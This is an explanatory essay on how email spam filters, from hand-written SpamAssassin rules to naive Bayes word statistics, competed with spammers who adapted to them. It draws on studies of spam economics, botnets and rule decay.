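# Email spam filters against spammers: how a narrow AI system kept up with an adversary

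## What a spam filter does and why spammers keep changing

Email spam is unwanted bulk email. A spam filter is a program that decides whether to send an incoming message to the inbox, send it to the spam folder or block it. Filters of the 1990s relied mostly on hand-written rules. Later filters added statistics on the words in a message, then records about the machines and domains that send mail, and most recently large language models. Spammers found some way to counter each of these methods.

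A spam filter is an example of narrow AI, meaning a system built for one bounded task. It takes in a message and sends it to one of three destinations. But anyone who knows an email address can send anything to it, and some senders make their living by getting past the filter.

What counts as spam is partly a matter of taste. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) proposed defining it as "unsolicited automated email", because an email from a neighbour offering a bicycle he knows you want is unsolicited and commercial but still welcome. Large email providers decide what counts as spam by what their users report.

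### A classifier with a threshold

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, here spam and legitimate mail. It typically computes a score for each message, such as the probability that the message is spam, and treats the message as spam if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter treats as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

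The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, as Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues showed in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* in 2000. Suppose that losing a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting one spam through, and that a message has probability p of being spam. The expected loss is λ(1 − p) from blocking the message and p from delivering it, so blocking is better when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). They tested three values of λ on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list mixed with 481 spam messages, picking the best vocabulary size for each value.

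| One lost legitimate message equals | Threshold | Share of spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 spam let through | 0.5 | 82.8% |
| 9 spams let through | 0.9 | 78.4% |
| 999 spams let through | 0.999 | 63.1% |

At the strictest setting, losing one legitimate message counted for more than catching all 481 spams, so a filter that lost even one scored worse than no filter. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that their filter was not safe enough to delete the mail it blocked, but was useful where senders got a chance to resend. The catch rates come from a small and very old collection of mail, but the method of weighing lost messages against caught spam still applies.

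*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, describes one of the first filters to learn from examples, which used a threshold of 999 to 1. Graham chose 0.9, but said the choice hardly mattered for his filter because few messages scored near the middle. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, the data-mining researcher Tom Fawcett pointed out that only the user knows how much harm each kind of error does. A missed spam is a slight irritation, but a legitimate message that vanishes from the server may be a job offer, and neither the sender nor the recipient will know it went missing. The damage is much smaller if the message lands in a folder the user checks occasionally.

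Graham noticed that false positives grow more dangerous as filters improve, because users have less reason to check the spam folder. If they do have to check it, the filter saves them little work. As Specter reported in *Damn Spam* (2007), Gmail's product manager thought that people who regularly miss important mail "lose their faith in e-mail completely". This asymmetry between losing real mail and letting spam through hampers defenders throughout the contest. They could stop nearly all spam by blocking every doubtful message, but their users would leave.

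### Why spam pays

Sending spam costs almost nothing. In 2002 the lowest rate Graham knew of was about $200 for a million messages. At best 15 of those million recipients responded, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, but that is still only about $13 per response, and many products earn more than that. If each of the million recipients spends one second deleting the message, together they lose about 280 hours. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, even though the cost estimate covers only the United States.

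Graham found the same arithmetic encouraging. A filter that stops 95% of spam makes it twenty times as expensive to reach a given audience, raising the cost of a response from $13 to about $267, and he thought few spammers had margins that could absorb this. Five years later John Scarrow, the head of anti-spam technology at Microsoft, told Specter that someone who used to send 50,000 messages to get a response now had to send a million, and did. Spammers had stayed in business despite the same twentyfold increase.

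The price of sending spam, which Graham's calculation had assumed would stay constant, changed largely because of botnets. A botnet is a set of hijacked computers that its operator can rent out to send spam, usually without the owners' knowledge. Specter writes that this became a business in 2003, when spammers began paying people to write viruses that would hijack computers. One of these viruses, Sobig, infected millions of machines.

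*The Underground Economy of Spam*, by Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, draws on data from 16 servers that belonged to the operators of a spam botnet named Cutwail. Hosting companies gave the researchers access to the servers in 2010. On an average day the botnet had about 121,000 distinct internet addresses online, and in less than four weeks that summer it delivered 87.7 billion messages to receiving mail servers. Its customers had a web interface in Russian or English, an instruction manual and a support team.

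On a private forum for spammers, which the same researchers copied, the going rate was $100 to $500 per million messages, so the lowest price was half of Graham's $200. Buying in bulk was much cheaper. For $10,000 a month, a customer could rent a botnet able to send 100 million messages a day, or a little over $3 per million at full capacity. These prices date from 2010 or earlier, but they show how a sender could absorb a twentyfold penalty.

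The volume of spam grew accordingly. The first spam went out in 1978, when a marketing man at the Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. *Stopping Spam*, by Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, puts the number of recipients at about 400, while Specter says he picked 600 addresses. Spam made up about 10% of email in 1998 and as much as 80% by 2007.

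The starting figure is uncertain because it traces back to one corporate network in 1997. Specter gives 5% for 2001 and more than 70% for 2004, so the estimates don't fit one smooth curve, but they agree that spam's share rose steeply in the early 2000s. Figures from Microsoft's Hotmail provide a decent check on the later end. In 2007 it was processing four billion messages a day and delivering 600 million, which puts spam at 85% of what arrived.

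### An opponent who tests

Spam would change even if nobody filtered it. Fawcett tracked words through a year of one archive and found that "christmas" surged in the last weeks, while "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged in week 18, during a wave of bank-transfer scams. In April 2003 there was a flood of spam for playing cards with the faces of wanted Iraqi officials, which then faded. Researchers use the term concept drift for this change over time in what a classifier has to recognise. A filter that learns from recent mail can keep up with much of this drift.

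*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes drift, in which data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier, from the changes spammers make on purpose. Spammers respond to the filter, so deploying a good one changes the spam that follows, and methods designed for drift do not account for this. According to the paper, the only remedy at the time was for people to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly.

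Researchers described the contest as a game. The spammer has a message that the filter would block. He looks for the cheapest alteration that would bring its score below the threshold, and he sends the altered version if the alteration costs less than he gains by getting through. Otherwise he leaves the message alone. For the mathematics, they assumed that he knows the filter completely, which is rarely true.

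Spammers compensate by testing their messages. Each Cutwail server that Stone-Gross and colleagues examined ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter. The server checked every customer's message with SpamAssassin before a mailing, and the customer could adjust the wording until the filter no longer marked it as spam. To test a message against a webmail provider, whose filter can't be downloaded, spammers can open an account there and send the message to themselves. They therefore know whether a message will get through before they send it in bulk, while the people who run the filter tend to find out from the spam it missed.

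Whatever else a spammer changes, a person must still be able to read the message and act on it. Graham thought this was decisive. He wrote that spammers could get round any other barrier, but they still had to deliver their message. About 95% of the spam he collected contained a link, and nearly all the rest asked for a phone call or a reply, or offered some stock to buy. Dalvi and colleagues include this limit in their game as a cost, since no spammer will disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling. Spammers can still disguise their words a good deal before that point, because most people can read "v.ia.g.ra" and a filter that looks for the exact word will miss it.

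The constraint probably helps the defender less than Graham hoped. He argued that a person hired to read someone's mail would have little trouble throwing out the spam. But he also predicted that spammers would retreat to a single friendly line followed by a link, and such a line contains very little that anyone could recognise. Androutsopoulos and colleagues observed that blind mass mailing makes a message spam, whatever its content. Text classifiers work because spammers happen to write in a distinctive style about a narrow set of topics. A bland message sent to two million strangers is still spam, but its text doesn't show this, so the evidence has to come from the link, the sender and the number of copies.

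### Four places where a defence can adapt

Suppose two million people receive this email on a Tuesday morning: "The county has moved your hive inspection to Thursday. To keep your slot, please pay the £3 booking fee at hive-visits.example." The linked page collects card numbers. Nobody has tried a beekeeping fraud before, and the message uses only ordinary words. The spammer registered the domain on Monday and sends the mail from a rented botnet. The filter gives it a spam probability of 0.2, so the message goes to the inbox.

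People can change what they do. An analyst at the email provider reads the complaints and writes a rule that blocks any message with a link to that domain, or any that mentions both a hive inspection and a fee. An investigator may get the payment page taken offline or find out who is behind it. People can respond to something wholly new and act outside the mail system, but they are slow, and by Friday the spammer has changed the message to one about chimney inspections.

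A filter can be retrained without anyone understanding the trick or changing the filter's design. When enough recipients report the message as spam, their copies join the examples the filter learns from, and it gives more weight to words such as "hive", "slot" and "fee" as signs of spam. The chimney version shares most of the message's wording, so it now gets a higher spam score too. Unfortunately, a genuine notice from a county inspector also scores higher.

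Email providers can use records about senders to detect spam regardless of its wording. For example, a message might come from a domain that is one day old, through machines that have never sent ordinary mail and have tried thousands of nonexistent addresses in the past hour. A provider that keeps such records can reject the message whatever it says. Spammers respond by sending from somewhere with a clean history, either by buying new machines or by breaking into a reputable sender's account.

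The remaining possibility is general reasoning in the filter itself, so that it recognises a new kind of spam from its meaning, with no new training, list or rule. Such a filter might work out from the first copy that a public office is unlikely to collect fees through an unfamiliar address, and that this recipient has never mentioned bees. But some counties may well charge for inspections through an outside company, and then neither a filter nor a careful human reader could tell from the text alone whether the message is spam.

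A provider can make a spam mailing unprofitable without predicting it, even if it starts blocking the message only after ten thousand copies. At Graham's rate of 15 responses per million, the full mailing would bring in 30 responses, but the first ten thousand copies would bring in an average of only 0.15. This reasoning fails for a fraud written for one company's accountant, because a single success pays for the whole effort and there are no earlier copies to learn from.

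The case matters to AI safety because it bears on whether hostile, open-ended input forces a narrow system to become general. A program that only sorts mail looks easier to limit and check than one that reasons about whatever it reads. If analysts, retraining and sender records can cope with the hive message and whatever spammers send next, the adapting can happen outside the filter, and the filter itself can stay narrow. If filters can keep up only by reasoning about what messages mean, competition will push owners who wanted a sorter to use more general systems. Similarly, some researchers expect that training on varied tasks will favor learned optimizers, which are systems that search for their own ways to reach a goal.

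## The case for people: hand-written rules, analysts and investigators

Analysts who wrote rules and investigators who went after spammers' servers and banks both had successes, but the work was slow and some of the gains did not last.

### Patterns, scores and a threshold

SpamAssassin is a good example of a rule-based filter because anyone can read its rules. Each rule has a pattern and a score. The program looks for the patterns in a message's text and in its headers, the lines that record where the message came from and what software wrote it. It adds up the scores of the rules that match and treats the message as spam if the total is above a threshold, usually 5.0. It can also add points from a statistical filter and blocklists of known spam sources.

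One of the rules looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), give it as an example:

`/V(?:agira|igara|iaggra|iaegra)/i`

The pattern matches a V followed by any of the four endings, in capitals or small letters, so it finds "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". Somebody had to notice these spellings in spam and type them in, and a spammer who uses a fifth spelling gets past this rule.

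Scores let several weak signs add up. A message that contains one of the misspellings (2.5 points), an impossible date (1.5) and a subject line in capitals (1.3) scores 5.3, so the filter treats it as spam, though any two of these signs alone would have left it in the inbox. SpamAssassin's developers write the patterns themselves, but they have generally used a program to set the scores by fitting them to mail that people had already sorted.

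Some rules subtract points. A file of trial rules from Apache, the foundation that hosts SpamAssassin, takes one point off a message that looks like a reply, and one point off a message whose identifier has a form that Microsoft's Exchange mail server produces. A developer noted that the Exchange rule was there to avoid a false positive. Either deduction would lower the score of the message above to 4.3 and let it through. Since the rules are public, a spammer can also get a point taken off by making his message look like a reply.

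SpamAssassin can give other programs its verdict on a message, the score and the list of rules that produced the score (Apache slides, 2009). This is an advantage of hand-written rules, because someone who finds a legitimate message in the spam folder can see which rules put it there and fix them.

Patterns also go wrong in ways their writers don't foresee. Hearn (2014), who worked on Gmail's anti-abuse team, gives an example in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*. The first release of Gmail ran SpamAssassin, but Google soon found this inadequate and built its own filter, which used patterns only as a last resort. One of those patterns threw away the mail of an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, because her full name contains "via Gra". Its writer presumably wanted to catch spammers who put a space inside "Viagra".

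### Six releases of one filter

To find out how well hand-written rules kept up with spam, Guerra and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin on the same 2,223,353 spam messages. The messages dated from 1998 to 2010 and came from spam traps, addresses that nobody uses for real mail. The researchers switched off every rule that relied on a blocklist or other outside information, because they could not always get the old versions of those lists. The results therefore cover only rules that check a message's content, including its headers.

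The rules changed a great deal between releases.

| Release | Year | Rules | Added since the previous release | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | 2002 | 655 | | |
| 2.6.4 | 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

Over these five updates the developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268. Each update dropped between 26% and 53% of the existing rules.

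Guerra and colleagues then counted how many of each release's new rules matched an average message from each year. For every release, the number peaked around the time it came out, and for all but the newest, it then fell. The rules from 2002 lost their effect more slowly than the others.

Guerra and colleagues also identified the best release for each message, meaning the one with the most rules that matched it. Release 3.2.0, which came out in January 2007, was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They concluded that spammers start dropping their old tactics as soon as a release detects them.

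The fall is striking, but I would not attribute all of it to spammers reacting to the release, because the archive changed at the same time.

 

*Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) noted a spike in 2006 in the same archive. The archive's owner, Bruce Guenter, traced the spike to a single trap that accepted mail for any name at its domain. Most of what it received duplicated other spam, and he disabled it after 2006. If that trap supplied much of the 2006 mail, some of the difference between 2006 and 2007 comes from the change in traps. Ordinary drift would also produce a fall, because the developers wrote release 3.2.0 after seeing the spam of 2006. It would fit that year best even if no spammer had looked at a rule.

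Another analysis in the same study gives better evidence that new rules mattered. Guerra and colleagues grouped the messages by which releases scored them above 5.0 and found four groups.

| Share of messages | How the releases did |
|---|---|
| 41% | The 2002 release caught 57%, and later ones caught 79% to 98% |
| 36% | Releases up to 2004 caught at most 7%, the 2005 release 22%, and the last two at least 99% |
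| 12% | The 2009 release caught practically all, and earlier ones at most 20% |
| 11% | No release caught more than a third |

When the groups are weighted by size, the 2004 release caught about 35% of the whole archive and the 2009 release about 87%. A filter still using the 2004 rules would therefore have missed most of this spam, at least without help from blocklists or statistics. But the archive contains no legitimate mail, so these figures don't measure false positives, and a ruleset that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

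Guerra and colleagues think the 41% is "classical" spam, which uses words such as "Viagra" without disguise. About 20% of the spam at the end of the period they studied was still of this kind, years after every filter could recognise it, apparently because some spammers never updated their software.

### What spammers do after a rule catches them

Calton Pu and Steve Webb had already used the archive in 2006, in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, to follow individual tricks over time. They used "extinction" for a trick that spammers give up almost entirely, and "coexistence" for one they keep using even though filters detect it. A third group, "complex", held the tricks that fluctuated too much for either label.

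Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study with 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of the tricks went extinct, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Pu and Webb did not publish their sorting method and Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own. Irwin and Friedman's method also counts a trick as extinct if it was consistently absent from the mail, so a rule that never matched anything would add to the total.

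Guerra and colleagues compared how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%, and a string of zeros in the message identifier fell from 15% to almost nothing. Both are easy for a spammer to change. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after the filter began to detect them, and messages from machines that gave a name containing four numbers when they connected rose from 2% to 9%. Such names are typical of home computers, so the second rise probably reflects the growth of botnets more than any effect of the filter.

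The scoring system may explain some of the coexistence. A rule usually adds only a point or two, so a message that matches one can still get through if its total score stays below 5.0.

It is also hard to show that a rule caused a spamming trick to die out. Pu and Webb credited filters with the decline of HTML tricks that began at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin's rules against those tricks first appeared in 2004. Other filters may have blocked the tricks earlier, or spammers may have dropped them for other reasons.

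Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that spam evolves slowly and that its volatility is a myth. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, he ran SpamAssassin's rules on 2,500 spam messages and used principal component analysis, a method that compresses many overlapping measurements into a few summary scores. Two scores kept 86% of the information. The one that carried 70% stayed stable over time, and the one that carried 16% changed. Sullivan's data came from about 12,000 messages that Juntunen had saved since late 2000. When the developers of another filter worried about testing on old mail, Juntunen (2004) also told them that spam changes slowly.

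Sullivan's method could measure only features that SpamAssassin already had rules for, so a new trick that no developer had noticed would not have shown up as change. His mail also came from the early years, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spam changed more slowly before 2002 than later. His conclusion may well hold for the spam he studied but not for the spam of 2006.

Some evidence from inside the SpamAssassin project supports him, though. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a post by the developer Justin Mason, tracks how one rule performed on mail from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule checked the string of characters that separates the parts of a message, such as its text and an attachment. Readers never see this string, but some spamming software wrote it in a distinctive format. The rule matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail.

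A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it appeared in the public code the next day. It kept working about as well until the official release four months later, in September, and then declined slowly. In May 2005 it was still catching a good portion of spam. If spammers had been reading the code, the rule should have stopped working within weeks. Mason guessed that many spammers used pirated software and could not get updates, and that those who could adapt cared more about getting past AOL's filter.

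This did not last for everyone, since by 2010 the Cutwail botnet was testing its customers' messages against SpamAssassin before each mailing. McMaster University's *Spam Cycles* told users to expect more spam as spammers learned what the filter looked for, and less after the next rule update. Gmail avoided some of this by keeping its rules private. Hearn writes that large filters rely heavily on secrecy, and that in his experience it works well.

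### Analysts who read spam for a living

A small email provider could not afford to have someone write rules all day, so companies began doing it for many providers at once. *Managing Email with Brightmail* (Kane, 2002) describes how this worked at a regional internet provider that had previously left the job to its postmaster. Brightmail, a company in San Francisco, ran a large network of trap addresses. When a new mailing reached the traps, its computers counted the copies, and technicians at its operations centre read the messages and wrote rules to catch similar ones. Brightmail sent the rules to all its customers and withdrew them when the mailing stopped. If one provider received a new get-rich-quick scheme, the others could have a rule for it before the first copy reached them.

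Kane reports that complaints about spam fell, and that in three weeks no customer asked for a message that the filter had wrongly held back. The lack of requests is weak evidence about false positives, because the provider kept blocked mail in a directory that customers could not see. They could ask for a message only if they already knew it was missing. Staff did look through the blocked mail for the first few days.

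By about 2003 the operation was much larger. Newman reports in *Brightmail Steps Up Fight Against Spam With Version 5.0 Release* that Brightmail had a million decoy addresses, protected 275 million mailboxes and generally sent out new rules every five to ten minutes. According to an installation guide from Symantec, which bought the company in 2004, the operation had two million traps and centres on three continents. By this account, automatic tools evaluated the mail and issued the filters, while technicians monitored the tools and helped confirm that suspicious messages were spam.

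Terry Zink became a spam analyst at the filtering company Frontbridge in 2004, shortly before it became part of Microsoft. In *What does a spam fighter do all day?*, he explains that customers forwarded the spam they received to a shared mailbox. A program ranked the subject lines and web addresses in these messages by frequency. Zink went down the list looking for suspicious addresses, found all the messages that contained each one, and checked their headers to see which rules they had already matched. Then he wrote a new rule or raised the score of an old one.

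In summer 2006 spammers began putting their advertisements into attached pictures, which Zink's team was not ready for. New outbreaks came every week, and Zink worked on them six days a week. In *July 12*, a 2007 post written on his third anniversary in the job, he says that his own rules against image spam had blocked over a billion messages since the previous September. This shows how much spam one person can block when a computer applies his rules, though he doesn't say how many legitimate messages they blocked.

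Much less detail is public about what analysts do in 2025 and 2026, though language models now read some of the reported mail.

### Going after servers and money

In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California where the operators of several large botnets kept their control servers. The hijacked computers were still running, but many no longer received instructions, and the volume of spam fell sharply. In *2008: The year in spam* (2009), Google was already warning that spam kept coming back and that spammers were rebuilding their systems to be more decentralised and harder to detect. By late March 2009, spam had returned to about its earlier volume.

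Four months is short compared with the life of some SpamAssassin rules, but the shutdown affected a large share of the world's spam. It also helped people whose providers had poor filters. But investigators had to find a new target each time, and spammers learned not to keep everything in one place.

Whether such disruption could make spam unprofitable depends partly on how much spammers earn. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured this by infiltrating a botnet called Storm, whose hijacked computers received the operators' orders through other hijacked machines. The researchers ran eight of these go-betweens and changed the links in some of the spam to lead to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website.

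Visitors to the copy could fill a shopping basket, but got an error message when they tried to check out, so nobody paid or entered card details. The researchers argued that this did no new harm, because the same people would have received the same spam anyway, with a link to the real shop. They also had to exclude visits by security companies and other automated systems, which accounted for most of the requests to the site.

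| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. According to the site CircleID, the purchases would have totaled just over $2,700 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues thought online pharmacies paid the people who advertised them a commission of about 40% to 50%, which would be $1,080 to $1,350. They also cite an estimate that sending spam cost just under $80 per million messages at retail. At that price, the campaign would have cost nearly $28,000. Even at the cheapest bulk rate on the forum that Stone-Gross and colleagues copied, a little over $3 per million, it would have cost about $1,160.

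So a spammer who rented a botnet for this campaign would at best have done little better than break even. Storm's owners could send the spam more cheaply with their own machines, and the researchers saw only part of what they sent. The prices come from different years and 28 purchases is a small sample, but it seems a moderate increase in costs could have put some spammers out of business.

Investigators can reduce spammers' sales by taking the advertised shop offline, but they have to act quickly. Kanich and colleagues found that most visitors arrived within a day of the message, although 10% came between a week and a month later. If an investigator needs three days to close a shop, most of its visitors will already have come.

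Payments are a better target. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the domains and servers behind the shops it advertised, and made more than 100 purchases to see where the money went. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the drugs, software and replica goods on offer. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes, but a shop that loses its bank has to persuade another to accept it. A better filter could not have revealed this, because the bank's name does not appear in the email.

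### Inventors and operators

The best argument for people is that they supplied the new ideas. A filter that learns from words can learn that "hive" has become a sign of spam, but people had to think of looking inside pictures, setting traps and buying pills to see which bank takes the money. When a new kind of spam appeared, somebody had to notice it and build a response. Hearn recalls that around 2010 spammers who could no longer make money from their older methods began breaking into people's accounts and writing to their contacts. Google set up a new team under him, which worked on the problem for about two and a half years before declaring victory in early 2013.

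The SpamAssassin experiment also supports this argument, since the 2009 rules caught more than twice as much of the archive as the 2004 rules. But the argument is weaker than it seems, because people invented practically everything in computing during this period, including the filters that learn, so it is unsurprising that they also invented the defences against spam. The argument doesn't establish how often a new idea was necessary, or how much of the daily work needed a person. The objections to relying on people are mostly about this daily work.

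Speed is the most obvious problem. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues found in *On the Spam Campaign Trail* that a computer in the Storm botnet sent an average of 152 messages a minute. Even if a Brightmail technician wrote a perfect rule immediately, each machine could send between 760 and 1,520 messages in the five to ten minutes between updates. In practice, the response sometimes took far longer. A customer complained in a forum thread, *new spam types*, that Brightmail had still not identified a stock-tip mailing even though "heaps" of copies had reached his trap accounts. Google describes a virus that its automatic system began to quarantine on 1 October 2008, five hours before an anti-virus company supplied a signature for it. Google chose that example to advertise its product, but a machine sending 152 messages a minute could send 45,600 in five hours.

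Scale is also a problem for people writing rules by hand. Kreibich and colleagues collected about 22,000 different templates for Storm's messages in roughly six weeks, or more than 500 a day. Many of them must have shared a link or phrase that a single rule could catch, but someone still had to find it. Analysts coped by working on the most common spam first. Zink's team ranked reports by volume, and Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. This is a sensible way to reduce the amount of spam, but it doesn't help someone who receives a fraud written only for them.

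Analysts also have to write new rules about wording for each language. Hearn gives this as one of his reasons for avoiding such rules at Gmail, along with the fact that spammers can easily randomise their text. A list of misspellings of an English sales pitch is no use against the same pitch in Portuguese, and an analyst who cannot read Portuguese will struggle to write a safe replacement.

False positives, legitimate messages that the filter blocked, took up a surprising amount of analysts' time. Zink worked mainly on them for his first two years and handled about 90% of the cases his company saw. Symantec claimed fewer than one false positive per million messages, and credited this to writing most of its filters against particular mailings. The company warns in its guide that filters that look for general signs of spam can block much more legitimate mail. A rule narrow enough to be safe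 therefore tends to catch only one mailing, and someone has to write a new rule when the spammer changes the mailing.

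## Filters that learn word probabilities from past mail

A program can do much of this rule-writing itself if people give it enough mail they have already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. It counts how often each word appears in each group and uses the counts to classify new messages.

### An early filter at Microsoft

In the late 1990s several commercial products let users write their own rules against junk mail. Sahami and colleagues, who worked at Stanford and Microsoft, doubted that most users could write good rules and keep them up to date. They also wanted a filter that gave a probability instead of a yes or no, so that it would hide a message only if the message was almost certainly junk.

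Their filter used a method called naive Bayes. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a message is spam, given the words in it:

P(spam | words) = P(spam) × P(words | spam) / P(words)

Here P(words | spam) is the chance that a spam message contains this particular set of words. Nobody can estimate it by counting, because most messages contain a combination that has never occurred before. Naive Bayes gets round this by treating the words as independent of one another within each kind of mail, which is the naive part. It can then multiply the chances for single words:

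P(words | spam) = P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, "free" is ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "meeting" is five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. If a message contains both words, the odds that it is spam are 10 to 5, or a probability of 67%.

Sahami and colleagues let the program pick the 500 features that best separated spam from legitimate mail. The candidates included single words, about 35 phrases such as "only $", and about 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu and whether the message arrived at night. They trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones.

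| Features available | Spam caught | Legitimate mail treated as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 94.3% | 6.6% |
| Words and phrases | 94.3% | 5.3% |
| Words, phrases and other features | 98.3% | 0% |

The phrases, many of which came from an existing set of rules, hardly helped. The other features helped a lot, and the researchers had thought of most of them in one short meeting. People still supplied the features, but the program calculated how much weight to give each one.

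The results also show that the filter greatly overestimated the probability that the messages it caught were spam. At its threshold of 999 to 1, at most one in a thousand of those messages should have been legitimate, but when the filter used words alone, 29 in a thousand were. Sahami and colleagues also distrusted the probabilities and blamed the independence assumption.

They then trained the full filter on a year of one user's mail and tested it on the following week's mail. It caught 36 of 45 spam messages and wrongly caught 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories that the user did not much care about. The third was a spam message that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...".

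When Microsoft first shipped filters of this kind, it trained them on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then did not update them for many months. Spam was changing slowly enough that words such as "sex", "free" and "money" continued to indicate it. The company's researchers had already thought about updates, and a patent granted to Horvitz (2000), *Technique which utilizes a probabilistic classifier to detect "junk" e-mail*, describes a filter that retrains itself automatically as new examples come in.

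### Graham's algorithm

Graham spent about six months writing rules before he tried statistics. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more of his legitimate mail. When he switched to counting words, his program found signs of spam that he had missed. One was "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

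His algorithm is short enough to give in full.

1. Take about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, including their headers, and cut them into tokens. A token is usually a word, but it can also be a string such as "$7500".
2. Count how often each token occurs in each collection, and double the count for legitimate mail. Skip any token whose two counts then add up to less than 5.
3. Divide each count by the number of messages in that collection, treating any result above 1 as 1. Call the results b for spam and g for legitimate mail. The token's spam probability is b/(b + g), but never less than .01 or more than .99.
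4. When a new message arrives, look up its tokens, giving .4 to any the filter does not know. Keep the fifteen whose probabilities are furthest from .5.
5. Combine the fifteen probabilities p₁ to p₁₅ into one: P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)].
6. Treat the message as spam if P is above .9.

The doubling in step 2 protects legitimate mail. If a word occurs 80 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail, the plain counts would give it a spam probability of .89, but doubling the legitimate count lowers it to .80.

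In a typical spam message, all fifteen tokens had a probability of .99. Graham also gave an example with evidence on both sides. It is easiest to follow if each probability p is converted into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are positive for signs of spam and negative for signs of legitimate mail. Adding them up gives the same answer as the formula in step 5.

| Sign of spam | p | Log odds | Sign of legitimate mail | p | Log odds |
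|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| madam | .990 | +4.60 | shortest | .047 | −3.00 |
| promotion | .990 | +4.60 | mandatory | .047 | −3.00 |
| republic | .990 | +4.60 | standardization | .073 | −2.53 |
| enter | .908 | +2.28 | sorry | .082 | −2.41 |
| quality | .892 | +2.11 | supported | .090 | −2.31 |
| investment | .857 | +1.79 | people's | .090 | −2.31 |
| valuable | .823 | +1.54 | organization | .125 | −1.95 |
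| | | | very | .148 | −1.75 |
| **Total before rounding** | | **+21.51** | | | **−19.28** |

The sum is +2.23, which gives odds of about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of .9027. The filter therefore narrowly classified the message as spam.

"Republic" scored high mainly because it appears in Nigerian bank-transfer scams. This message was not one of those, but Graham thought the match was only partly luck, since dubious business offers often involve countries with "republic" in their names. He called "enter" a genuine miss, because the word usually came from unsubscribe instructions but was used innocently here. The filter can tolerate several such mistakes because it combines fifteen pieces of evidence.

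It is less robust to the choice of limits. Graham found .99 by trial and error. If he had chosen .98, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" would have contributed 3.89 each instead of 4.60, and the message would have received a spam probability of .53 and gone to his inbox. Few messages were this close, but the final probability depended partly on his settings.

### What Graham claimed, and what he measured

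Graham argued that spammers cannot hide their message. To beat the filter, they would have to make both the headers and the text of their mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail. Most people's ordinary mail contains few sales pitches, so he thought this would leave spammers very little room to advertise.

He also expected the filter to adapt as spam changed. Each user would have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and the filter would add each deleted message to the matching collection. If spammers replace a letter in an obscene word with a digit, the new spelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the old one, because no legitimate sender uses it. Nobody has to add the new spelling to a list, the way SpamAssassin's developers added "Viagra".

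Finally, Graham wanted every user to have a separate filter. He wrote about the programming language Lisp, and the word "Lisp" worked almost like a password for sending him mail. Spammers would not know the equivalent words for millions of other people. They also couldn't test a message on their own copy of the filter, because everyone's copy would be different, so they would have to send out a test mailing for every change.

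This is a good argument against a spammer who needs to know someone's friends and hobbies, but many of the words that helped a message past Graham's filter were not personal. His examples include "though", "tonight" and "apparently", and "sorry" and "very" both counted in favour of the message in the table. A spammer could guess that such words are common in most people's mail. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an online essay from the time, said personalisation was much less powerful than people thought. Spammers later added innocent words to their messages.

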